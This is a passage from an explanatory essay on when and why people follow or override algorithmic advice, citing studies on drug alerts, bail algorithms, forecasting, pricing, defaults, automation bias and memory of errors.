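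Override rates calculated from logs can also be too low, because some doctors withdraw an order after a warning and place it again later. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* describes such cases and counts an identical prescription for the same patient within 48 hours as an override.

### Whether doctors are right to override

Most studies assess overrides by having experts compare a sample of overridden warnings with the patients' records and published guidelines. In the 2020 review, the share of overrides that experts considered appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. Reviewers of the same cases usually agreed, so the range probably reflects real differences between hospitals and kinds of warning. The review also reports more harm from drugs after inappropriate overrides than after appropriate ones.

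Expert review assesses the decision but not its effect on the patient. Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed measured clinical outcomes. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, found eight studies, seven of them randomized trials, that compared care with and without interaction warnings, with 43,413 patients in total. The warnings modestly changed what clinicians prescribed but did not significantly reduce harmful interactions. The estimated odds of harm were 14% lower with warnings, with a plausible range from 44% lower to 34% higher.

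These trials tested the warnings, not whether clinicians were right to override them. The warnings would do little good if clinicians wrongly dismissed useful ones, or if most were useless and clinicians were right to dismiss them.

Clinicians seem to distinguish between cases. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* found that doctors in one emergency department overrode 57% of warnings for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least severely ill. Doctors in training overrode slightly more often than senior staff.

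*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) reports a larger difference. The study covered warnings about common painkillers, shown only for patients with a gene variant that slows the breakdown of these drugs. Clinicians overrode 37% of the warnings, less than half the usual rate for interaction warnings.

| Had the patient taken this kind of painkiller before? | Warnings | Overridden |
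|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1,412 | 60% |
| No | 949 | 4% |

Doctors have a reason to discount the warning when a patient has already taken such a drug without trouble. Rheumatologists treat many people who have taken painkillers for years, which may also help explain why they overrode 57% of these warnings and emergency staff only 4%. The study doesn't establish whether the overrides were safe, because a drug that a patient tolerated before can still cause harm.

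### The missing outcomes of bail decisions

In the United States, a bail judge decides whether a person charged with a crime waits for trial in jail or at home. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm gave each defendant points for factors such as age and past convictions, and recommended detaining the 16% it scored as most likely to be arrested again. Judges overrode 18% of all recommendations, including 54% of those to detain and 12% of those to release.

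Because the algorithm recommended release so often, slightly more than half of all overrides still went against the defendant. Some of these may not have been deliberate. The researchers counted defendants as detained if they didn't pay the bail the judge set, so the same decision could count as an override for a poor defendant but not for a richer one.

Under this city's law, judges must consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested for a new crime. But researchers can observe this misconduct only among people judges release, so when a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody finds out what that person would have done. Everyday apps have the same problem, since a driver who leaves the suggested route never learns how long that route would have taken.

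There is no data on how detained defendants would have behaved if released. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could therefore be anywhere from 0%, if all those defendants would have misbehaved, to 98%, if all would have behaved well.

Angelova and colleagues relied on the court assigning cases to judges more or less at random, which gave each judge a similar mix of defendants. They also compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because otherwise a lenient judge would look unskilled simply for releasing more people.

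Suppose a judge releases 83% of defendants. At the same rate, the algorithm would release the 83% with the lowest risk scores. To estimate how much misconduct that would cause, the researchers look at how all the judges treated this low-scoring group. Some judges released more of it than others, as in these invented figures:

| Share of the low-scoring group that the judge released | Misconduct among those released |
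|---|---|
| 85% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 13.0% |
| 95% | 13.5% |
| 100% (extrapolated) | 14.0% |

The last row gives the estimated misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the whole group. If 16.4% of the people the first judge released misbehaved, that judge's departures from the algorithm's ranking added 2.4 percentage points to the misconduct rate.

In the real data, the judges' overrides increased misconduct by about 15% on average. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify who belongs to which group, but the shares were similar when the researchers changed the method of extrapolation or counted only certain kinds of misconduct.

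The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, and the worse ones on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

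In hiring, managers with high override rates ended up with worse hires, according to a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li that Angelova and colleagues cite. Employers see only part of the outcome, because they never learn how well the applicants they rejected would have done the job.

### Who takes the blame

A driver who ignores Waze rarely has to explain why, but a judge who releases someone against an algorithm's advice may have to answer for what that person does next. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common. Albright suggests that the recommendation protected judges from some of the blame if the decision turned out badly. If so, a judge could follow it without trusting the algorithm's predictions.

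Elections have a similar effect in the other direction. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct rates barely changed, so the extra compliance didn't make the decisions noticeably better. Changes in the judges' trust in the algorithm seem unlikely to explain this timing.

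### Stock, forecasts and boxes

Companies usually let staff override the quantities that software computes because staff may know something the software doesn't, such as that a competitor is about to close. Demand planners override often. *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, by Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, reports that planners at one pharmaceutical company adjusted around 90% of the software's forecasts, though rates vary widely between companies.

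Sales forecasts are easier to evaluate than bail decisions, because both the software's forecast and the planner's revision can be compared with later sales. If the software predicts 100 units, the planner changes this to 120 and customers buy 115, the planner has cut the error from 15 to 5. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies in *Forecast value added in demand planning* and found that planners' adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of products.

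More accurate forecasts don't always increase profit, so two field experiments in the car-parts trade measured profit directly. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020) randomly varied, across a retailer's stores, whether merchants could override a data-driven tool. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%, but raised it for products whose sales were still growing. The tool probably had less sales history to learn from for those products, which would make the merchants' own knowledge more useful.

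Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, found the opposite overall result. Merchants who could adjust the forecasts fed into an inventory algorithm raised profitability by 4.92% compared with full automation. Growing products are unlikely to explain the whole gain, because they made up only 521 of the 17,476 products in the study.

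The results may differ because of what the merchants were allowed to change. A merchant who corrects a forecast adds knowledge about demand and lets the algorithm calculate how much to stock, while one who overrides the final decision replaces that calculation too. This would be useful for designers to know, but the experiments may have differed in other ways, and only 24 merchants took part in the 2025 experiment.

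Warehouse workers override much less. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studied packers at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, where software tells them which items to put in which box and in what order. The packers overrode these instructions for 5.8% of packages, which slowed packing on average.

Sun and colleagues attribute some departures to packers' better information. For example, a packer might see that a coat will fold into a smaller space than the software allows for. Other departures happen because the instructions are too awkward to carry out exactly. If a packer tries the suggested box and can't fit everything in, taking a larger one is a forced departure rather than an override.

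The researchers then built a new version of the software that predicted when packers would switch to a larger box and suggested one from the start. They randomly assigned orders to the old or new version. Among the packages the new version targeted, the share that packers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and packing time fell by 4.5%. This shows that the company could save time by anticipating overrides, but not that packers would have been faster if the company had forced them to obey.

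Letting staff see how an algorithm works can make them override it more. MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?* describes an experiment at Tapestry, a company that owns several lifestyle brands. Employees deciding how many of each product to send to each shop received recommendations from either an algorithm they could understand or an opaque one. They were more willing to accept the opaque algorithm's recommendations. When they understood the algorithm, they could inspect its reasoning, find what looked like a fault and overrule it.

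The employees also knew that colleagues had helped to develop and test the opaque algorithm, so its opacity may not be why they accepted it. MIT Sloan gives no override rates and doesn't say whether the overrides were mistakes or corrected real faults, which the explanation is meant to help employees find.

### Overriding one step of a strategy

People can choose to use an algorithm and still reject many of its suggestions. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) had 300 people play the owners of competing firms. In each round, two firms each set a price between 0 and 5. Sixty simulated customers, who would pay up to 4, bought from the cheaper firm or split evenly if the prices were equal.

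The two firms earn the most together when both charge 4, which gives each 4 × 30 = 120. A firm that undercuts with 3 earns 3 × 60 = 180 that round and leaves its rival with nothing. The algorithm in the experiment had learned a rule that discourages this. It charges 4 if both firms charged 4 or both charged 1 in the last round. Otherwise it charges 1.

In one group, participants could let the algorithm set their prices for a whole game, and they did so 53% of the time. In another, the algorithm only recommended prices. Participants chose to use it 82% of the time but often didn't follow its recommendations. When it recommended a price of 4, they chose another price in 21% to 50% of cases, depending on the game. When it recommended 1, they charged more in 32% to 43% of cases.

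Each override could lead to several more. After one firm undercut the other, the algorithm recommended a price of 1 until both firms charged it in the same round, so each refusal to go that low kept the recommendation at 1 for another round. These low-price phases lasted 1.9 rounds on average, and one of the first in a game lasted 21.

| Both owners used the algorithm, and | Average profit per firm per round |
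|---|---|
| couldn't override it | 120 |
| could override it | 69 |

Two firms that always follow the algorithm earn exactly 120, so overrides account for the whole difference. Participants had practised against the algorithm and had seen how well it performed in an earlier experiment, so they probably didn't override it out of simple ignorance. Normann and colleagues suggest a limited form of algorithm aversion, in which people accepted the algorithm in general but rejected its advice when following it looked costly.

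These overrides were bad for the firms but good for their customers. In the final game, the lower of the two prices averaged about 2.2 when participants received recommendations and 3.1 when they had no algorithm. Regulators worry that pricing algorithms will learn to keep prices high, but here human overrides prevented that.

Good advice can also fail because it helps only if a person fits it into the rest of their plan. In *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making*, Lee and Sinchaisri discuss an experiment in which 1,011 online workers managed a simulated kitchen. Partway through, the fastest cook left, and players had to make four burgers with a sous-chef and a slower server. One group received an algorithm's tip to have the server cook two of the burgers, while another received earlier players' recommendation to have the server cook only one.

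The algorithm's tip to have the server cook two burgers cuts the sous-chef's cooking from 24 steps to 16, which leaves the sous-chef more time for chopping and serving. The tip looks wrong because the server takes 12 steps to cook a burger and the sous-chef takes eight. Players followed it 24% to 48% of the time, compared with 83% to 88% for the human tip. Yet 19% of those who received it found the best possible solution by the last round, compared with under 1% of the other players.

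One player tried the algorithm's tip once, needed 41 steps, gave up on it and then needed 38 in every later round. Another followed the tip throughout and needed 36 steps at first, then the minimum of 34 in each remaining round. The first player's override was a reasonable response to a bad result, but players needed some practice before the tip worked.

### Advice that people have to ask for

The highest override rates can come from people who never looked at the advice. The U.S. Army's *Most people overlook artificial intelligence despite flawless advice* (2019) describes an online game based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. In every round, players could see an AI's suggestion only if they opened it. Two-thirds of their decisions differed from the AI's suggestion, regardless of how many mistakes the AI made.

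The headline overstates this result, because the two-thirds is a share of decisions rather than people, and only some versions of the AI were flawless. Many of the disagreements may not have been overrides, since someone who never opened the advice and chose at random between the two options would disagree with it half the time. Most everyday apps avoid this problem by showing their suggestions automatically, although drivers often leave the satnav off.

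Players who said beforehand that they knew the game well used the AI less, even after the researchers accounted for its accuracy. They scored significantly worse than players who claimed to know less, so their confidence was a poor guide to when they could do without help. When the AI gave reasons for its suggestions, these players didn't follow it more often, and they became less aware of what was happening in the game. The least competent players were the most likely to say afterwards that they trusted the AI, even though they had mostly neglected its suggestions.

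## Why following is usually the easier or better choice

People usually follow a suggestion because overriding it takes effort and they have no strong reason to think they would do better. Both reasons can apply even to someone who has little trust in the system. Experiments show that people override less when overriding takes more work, and that many keep whatever a system has already chosen for them. There is less evidence that people stop paying attention because they see too many prompts.

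### When overriding pays

Suppose a navigation app suggests one road and the driver is thinking of taking another. Let *p* be the chance that the driver's road is better, *B* the gain if it is, *H* the loss if it isn't, and *c* the effort of overriding. Overriding pays on average if:

pB − (1 − p)H > c

Suppose the driver's own road saves six minutes if it is better and loses four if it is worse, and the driver would give up one minute to avoid having to find the way. The rule becomes 10p − 4 > 1, so *p*, the chance that the driver's road is better, must exceed 0.5. A driver with a vague hunch might put that chance at 40%, and would lose a minute on average by taking their own road, counting the effort of finding the way. If the driver can see a barrier across the suggested road, they are almost certain, and gain about five minutes by turning off.

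Trusting the app lowers *p*, because a driver who trusts it will doubt that their own road is better. But *p* is also low for a driver who distrusts the app and doesn't know the area. If the effort of overriding were as bad as losing seven minutes, overriding would not be worthwhile even for a driver who was certain their road was better.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive a similar rule for AI advice. A person can accept the AI's answer for nothing or make an effort to work out their own. They should accept if:

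AI's chance of being right ≥ their own chance − effort ÷ (reward + penalty)

If a right answer earns £1, a wrong one costs £1 and avoiding the effort of working out the answer is worth 20p, saving that effort makes up for a drop in accuracy of 10 percentage points. Someone who would be right 80% of the time should then accept the answer of any AI that is right at least 70% of the time. People can therefore rely on an AI that is less accurate than they are without misjudging its accuracy.

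Few people make these calculations at a junction, and people act on the chances they believe, which may not be the real ones. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that when a task demands more than people can process, they may accept a model's output without checking it.

### When checking pays

Before people can override a wrong suggestion, they have to notice that it is wrong. Checking pays on average if:

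error rate × chance of finding the error × loss from the error > cost of looking

If 1% of suggestions are wrong and a two-second check catches half of the errors, checking saves time only if an error would waste more than 400 seconds, or nearly seven minutes. Few wrong autocorrections waste that much. With a 10% error rate, the threshold would be 40 seconds. People therefore have less reason to check more accurate software, and a sensible person may catch a smaller share of its errors.

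The loss in this rule is an average, so a rare disaster can account for most of it. Suppose 1% of suggestions are wrong, and 99 in 100 errors waste ten seconds while the other wastes 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. The average loss per error is about 1,010 seconds, so a two-second look at each suggestion is worthwhile. But the serious error turns up only once in 10,000 suggestions. Most people will have seen only minor errors and will reasonably conclude that checking wastes their time. A programmer approving an AI agent's commands may be in this position.

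### Agreement

People often follow a suggestion because they would have done the same thing anyway. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, about 70% of people's first answers already matched the AI's.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue before and after seeing an AI's advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, the expert moved to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. The change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38.

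The paper divides 38 by 560 to get an automation bias rate of about 7%. The rate is low partly because the 560 cases include some where the AI was right or the expert already agreed with it, so the bias could not have appeared. When wrong advice contradicted an expert's right answer, the experts may have followed it much more often than 7% of the time.

If people rarely override suggestions because they already agree with them, they will override far more often when a suggestion differs from their first answer. Overrides would also rise sharply if the system started making suggestions at random.

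### Learned accuracy

People may also follow a system because they have found that it is usually right. If so, they will probably rely on it most for the tasks it does best, and less after they notice errors.

Holstein and colleagues had 180 people label distorted pictures with the help of an AI. Under ordinary pay, participants accepted the AI's label for 73% of the pictures on which it did better than people, and for 22% of those on which people did better. But they could see the AI's confidence in each label and how hard each picture was, so they may not have learned from experience when to accept its labels.

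Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested learning more directly. They asked 2,784 people to check ten greenhouse gas figures. Participants were told that an AI had taken the figures from company reports, but the researchers had prepared them. The first three figures were all right for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half, but this made no meaningful difference to how people treated the other seven. Three examples may be too few to change someone's mind, and participants had to spot the errors themselves.

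### Defaults

People often stay with an option someone else preselected. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. In choices between two options, preselecting one raised the share who ended up with it by 27 percentage points on average, compared with making people opt in. The effect varied widely. Ten of the 58 results showed no significant effect, and two showed the opposite effect.

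Jachimowicz and colleagues discuss three reasons people tend to keep a default. They may take it as advice, see it as something they already have, or find it easier to leave alone. Defaults had more influence when the first two reasons applied. Taking a default as advice is close to trusting whoever set it, so trust can be part of why people keep it.

A default changes what people do only if they would otherwise have chosen something else. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) describes an organ donation study in which 82% of people agreed to donate when that was the default, 79% when there was no default, and 42% when the default was not to donate. So although 82% of people followed the first default, it raised agreement by only three percentage points, while the default not to donate lowered it by 37. The paper adds that more recent research has found smaller and less consistent effects.

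Changing the default is the best way to find out how much it matters, because people who followed the old one out of inertia will also stay with the new one. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) did this with search engines in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*. Their experiment involved 2,354 desktop users in the United States, according to their ProMarket article. When Google users had to choose a search engine, Bing's share rose by only 1.1 percentage points, so the effort of switching was not what kept most of them with Google. But when the researchers changed the default to Bing, many users didn't switch back. Some may have come to like Bing, while others may not have thought about it.

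The size of the effect can also depend on where and how someone changes the default. Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2025) found in *Competition and Defaults in Online Search* that changes to default settings cut Google's market share by less than one percentage point in the European Economic Area but by more than ten in Russia and Turkey.

Habit can also act as a default. Drivers take their usual road unless they decide otherwise, which may be why many people in Atlanta wanted to save several minutes before they would leave it. This inertia raises the override rate for navigation apps.

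### Effort

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) varied how hard it was to check an AI's suggestions. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, and the AI was right 80% of the time. People followed more wrong suggestions in medium-sized mazes than in small ones.

That could be because larger mazes take more effort or because people are worse at solving them. The researchers also varied the AI's explanation, which better separates these possibilities. In the largest mazes, people followed fewer wrong suggestions if the screen highlighted the AI's path, which showed where it went through a wall. A written list of turns, which takes much longer to trace, didn't help. In one version, the part of the path beyond the wall turned blue, and nobody followed a wrong suggestion, but only 15 people saw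 that version.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to keep trust from varying by not telling participants how accurate the AI was or, in the main part of the experiment, whether their answers were right. The differences between explanations therefore probably reflect how much work checking took. In another experiment, participants valued the highlighted path, which reduced that work, at about 17 more credits, on a scale of 100, in medium mazes than in small ones.

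Beck and colleagues varied the effort required to override an AI. Half of their participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's, while the others only had to mark it as incorrect. Those who had to type rejected fewer of the AI's figures. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others.

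Extra effort thus lowered both the catch rate and the false override rate. A better sense of when the AI was wrong would have raised the catch rate and lowered the false override rate. Greater trust could also lower both rates, so a researcher who wants to isolate the effect of effort has to change the number of steps while keeping the suggestions the same.

Paying people for their effort can also change how much they seem to rely on an AI. Under ordinary pay, Holstein and colleagues' participants accepted the AI's label without trying to solve the picture themselves about half the time. This fell to 13% when they could earn a bonus for each picture they solved correctly on their own. But many chose to solve a picture and then entered the AI's answer to collect the bonus. Such copying rose from 17% under ordinary pay to 45%, and accuracy fell slightly. Counting only how often people pressed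 "accept" would have made them look much more independent than they were.

The bonus worked better when the researchers offered it only for pictures on which the AI had low confidence. On pictures that people handled better than the AI did, accuracy rose from 50% to 57%. Participants also completed fewer pictures in the five minutes they had, partly because the task became more mentally demanding.

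Time pressure should make people follow suggestions more often, because it leaves them less time to check. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, however, the experts gave up right answers at about the same rate with and without time pressure, though their errors were larger under pressure. With only 38 such cases, the study could easily have missed a modest change in the rate.

### Having no better idea

A person who can't judge a suggestion has little basis for choosing something else. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports how readers rated scans on which an AI marked aneurysms that weren't there. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Only nine readers took part, so one or two unusual people could have affected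 the result for a whole group.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram study in which experience gave less protection. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten were all right, to make the product look credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
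|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The gap between the columns overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because correct ones may have helped people do better than they would have alone. Still, even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

Inexperienced people may follow AI suggestions because they have no better idea, but they may also trust AI more. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found that wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers, who trusted the AI less. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing cases that the same person can and can't solve alone. Someone who follows for lack of a better idea will follow wrong advice only on the cases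 they can't solve.

### Shifting the blame

Following a recommendation can protect a person from blame if the decision turns out badly. Albright's study of bail decisions in Kentucky is the best evidence for this, because the judges already had the algorithm's risk scores before the state added a recommendation. In June 2011, the state began recommending that judges not require money bail from defendants with low or moderate scores. The scores were still calculated the same way, but lenient decisions in these cases became about 50% more common.

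Under the new policy, judges also had to consider the scores, which Albright estimates they had been using in only about 80% of cases. Some of the increase could come from judges who had started to look at them, and the estimate of 30% to 40% for marginal cases allows for this. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people facing minor charges who had no risk factors, even though a risk score would have given judges almost no new information about them.

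Judges may have followed the recommendation to avoid blame or because they saw it as an instruction from the state. If blame is the reason, people should follow most closely when others can see a failed override and trace it to them, and less closely when they are held equally responsible for mistakes they make by following.

### Habituation to prompts

Habituation means responding less to something after seeing it many times. In Anthropic's planted-command test, refusals fell over a session, which fits habituation, but people who click quickly also reach more prompts, which could also explain the fall. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes conflicting evidence from healthcare that familiarity with a system can dull clinicians' attention, but experience can also make them more confident in their own decisions and so less reliant on technology.

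Faster responses don't prove habituation either. Beck and colleagues' participants averaged 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each later table, but they may have sped up because they learned how to do the task.

A better test would show each person a bad prompt at a random point in the sequence. If habituation makes people miss bad prompts, they should miss them more often after a long run of prompts and notice them more often after a break or a change in the prompt's appearance. Someone who has instead learned that the prompts are nearly always safe would have no reason to look harder when only the prompt's colour changes.

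Being busy can have a similar effect to repetition, making even the first prompt easy to miss. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier studies, found that people monitor automation less carefully when other tasks compete for their attention.

### Automation bias

Automation bias includes both acting on an automated system's incorrect advice and overlooking problems that the system fails to flag, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A 2012 review of 74 papers by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, quoted in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, called the effect "fairly robust" across research fields. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that the effect's size and persistence seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

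The term "automation bias" describes what people do more than why they do it. People may accept a suggestion without checking it properly because checking takes effort, because they have become used to accepting suggestions, or because they defer to a supposed expert. Automation bias is most useful as a separate explanation when people already have a good answer and could easily give it, but accept a wrong one instead.

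*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) comes close to testing this. Participants in an identification task sometimes received wrong AI advice on easy items. An estimated 8% of cadets at West Point, the US military academy, followed it, compared with 18% of the general public. Some of them might have made the same mistake without advice, so the effect of the advice could be smaller than these figures suggest. Banker and Khetani's charger experiment included people who received no recommendation. They chose an inferior charger far less often than people who received a supposedly algorithmic recommendation for one.

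Attitudes to AI may contribute too, though the evidence is mixed. About 1,200 of Beck and colleagues' participants had answered questions about AI and automation at least a week before the task. Sceptics caught more errors than those with more favourable views, but also rejected more correct figures. Attitudes predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, by contrast, people's beliefs about AI did not significantly predict whether they followed wrong advice.

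### Learning without feedback

Experience may not correct people who rely on a system too much or too little, because they often see only the result of the option they chose. A driver, for example, learns how long the chosen route took but not how long the other would have taken, whether they followed the app or ignored it.

De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, analyse this problem mathematically, using the example of a doctor who decides on biopsies with a machine's advice. If the doctor performs the biopsy, the result shows whether the machine was right. Without a biopsy, the doctor doesn't find out, and so has no reason to change their opinion of the machine.

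Suppose the doctor thinks the machine is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or poor (right 60% of the time). The machine recommends a biopsy, and the doctor performs it.

If it finds disease: chance that the machine is good = 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%

If it finds nothing: chance that the machine is good = 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 20%

One visible mistake lowers the doctor's opinion of the machine by 30 points, while one visible success raises it by only 10. This update is correct, so losing a lot of confidence after a single error isn't always irrational algorithm aversion. But a doctor who then stops performing the biopsies the machine recommends will never see how many of those recommendations were right, and could learn more only from biopsies performed against its advice.

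Mistaken reliance can last for the same reason. A doctor who accepts the machine's advice not to do a biopsy gets no result that could show the advice was wrong. De Véricourt and Gurkan show that under some conditions, decision-makers regularly overrule the machine but never learn whether it is better than they are, while under others they may wrongly conclude that it is.

ESMT Berlin, the business school where both researchers work, presented this explanation as an alternative to the view that people override algorithms because they naturally distrust machines. If a lack of feedback is the cause, people should change their minds once they see how the other option performs, while people with a fixed dislike of machines should not.

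The search engine experiment supports the first prediction. Google users who accepted payment to try Bing for two weeks came to think better of it, and 33% preferred to keep using it, according to Windows Central's *Bing was not as bad as I thought it was*. They could have tried Bing for free before the trial, but people who thought it was much worse than Google had no reason to.

People may never get useful feedback on some advice from AI chatbots. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, point out that many recommendations have no known right answer to compare them with.

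### Do people override more when more is at stake?

People who weigh costs and benefits should be more willing to make an effort when more depends on the result. In the driving example, multiplying both the gain and the loss by ten lowers the required *p* from 0.5 to 0.41. The required *p* can't fall below 0.4, however high the stakes, because the driver could still lose by overriding. Only drivers who were already close to overriding would change their decision.

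Higher stakes should lead people to catch a larger share of errors, mainly by making them check more carefully. If an error does ten times as much harm, checking for it is worth ten times as much effort.

Vasconcelos and colleagues paid 114 people to solve mazes, and each person worked at two rates, one cent and 50 cents per maze solved. People followed fewer wrong suggestions at the higher rate.

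Beck and colleagues found that a bonus had no meaningful effect, but theirs was much weaker. They offered 75p to the most accurate 10% of participants, so someone with an average chance of winning could expect 7.5p for the whole task, or less than a penny per table. Many errors were also hard to recognize. Participants caught 82% of mistyped figures but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for reporting emissions. A larger bonus wouldn't necessarily help people who looked carefully but couldn't see what was wrong.

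In the British chatbot trial, people followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice, although the researchers couldn't assign the stakes at random. Angelova and colleagues found that bail judges followed recommendations to detain more often just before an election, when the judges had more to lose. This is the opposite of the simple prediction that people follow advice less when the stakes are higher.

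The rule can explain the judges' behavior if a failed override is worse for them than a failed recommendation. In the driving example, raising only the loss from four minutes to 14 would raise the required *p* from 0.5 to 0.75. But researchers who choose the gains and losses after seeing what people did can make the rule fit almost any result. To test it, they need to measure or set the stakes beforehand, as Vasconcelos and colleagues did by fixing the pay for each maze.

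## Why the exceptions are remembered

People may remember an app's mistakes better than its successes, partly because they never notice many of the successes. This can make rare errors seem common. Experiments show that people become less willing to use an algorithm after watching it make mistakes, even when it outperforms them. But most of the memory research is about things like names, missed trains and baseball games, not everyday software.

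### How a 2% error rate could feel like 50%

Suppose autocorrect changes 1,000 words and gets 20 of them wrong. The writer later remembers 1% of the right corrections and 50% of the wrong ones:

Right corrections remembered: 980 × 1% ≈ 10

Wrong corrections remembered: 20 × 50% = 10

Someone who judged autocorrect by these memories would think it was wrong half the time. The two recall rates are assumptions, and no study appears to have measured them. The result depends on their ratio, which here is 50 to 1.

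| How much likelier people are to remember a wrong correction | Share of remembered corrections that are wrong, if 2% really are | The same, if 1% really are |
|---|---|---|
| 50 times | 51% | 34% |
| 10 times | 17% | 9% |
| 1.5 times | 3% | 1.5% |

A recall rate of 50% for wrong corrections may be too high. People in the copying study left 36% of wrong autocorrections in place, and they can't remember any they didn't notice. They are more likely to remember the ones they overrode, because they had to notice the error and stop to fix it.

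### Judging frequency from memory

The example depends on people judging how often something happens by what they can remember. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed in *Availability* that people often judge frequency by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works, because common things are easier to recall than rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall.

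In one study, 152 people judged whether each of five letters, including K, appears more often as the first or third letter of a word. All five are more common in third place, but it is easier to think of words that start with K. Of the 152 people, 105 wrongly chose first place for most of the letters.

In another study, people listened to 39 names. Nineteen belonged to very famous people of one sex, and 20 to less famous people of the other. One group wrote down the names they could remember, and on average recalled 65% of the very famous ones and 42% of the others. A second group judged whether the list had more men or more women, and 80 of these 99 people wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names.

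Famous names were only about 1.5 times as likely to be remembered as the others, but this misled most people because the list had almost equal numbers of men and women. The same ratio would make a 2% error rate feel like 3%. People recalled the names right after hearing them, though, and the ratio could be larger after several months.

Distinctive things can also seem more frequent than they are. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment in which Chapman showed people various pairs of words equally often. People thought they had seen "blossom–notebook" more often than "boat–notebook", which Chapman attributed to the distinctiveness of unusually long words. A wrong autocorrection may stand out among hundreds of right ones in the same way, but Chapman didn't test that.

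People can also judge frequency without recalling particular examples. Tversky and Kahneman note that people may rely on a general sense of how often something happens, and that their estimates of relative frequency are often quite accurate. Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013) describe earlier research in which media coverage distorted some estimates but others were remarkably accurate. Someone who has seen thousands of autocorrections may know that most are right, even if only the failures come to mind.

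How common errors seem may also depend on what brings them to mind. In *Memory and Probability*, Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues (2023) model how people estimate probabilities by retrieving experiences from memory. In their model, people overestimate the probability of unlikely events when something reminds them of those events and neglect them otherwise. Being asked how often autocorrect gets words wrong brings failures to mind, but typing an ordinary message doesn't. This could explain why someone might complain about autocorrect and then send a message without checking it.

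### Taking the worst case as typical

Morewedge, Gilbert and Wilson (2005), in *The least likely of times*, tested whether people recall unusual events and then base their expectations on them. According to PsyBlog's *See How Easily You Can Avoid The Memory Bias*, in one of three studies they randomly divided 62 subway passengers into groups. One group described any occasion when they had missed a train, another the worst occasion, and a third any three occasions.

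Passengers who could recall any missed train remembered one just as unpleasant as those recalled by passengers asked for their worst. All the passengers then predicted how they would feel if they missed their train that day. Those who had recalled any occasion made the gloomiest predictions. Those who had recalled their worst were more moderate, apparently because they knew it wasn't typical. *Overestimating the impact of future events* (Jarrett, 2005) reports the same pattern among sports fans who recalled their team's wins, so the effect isn't limited to bad memories.

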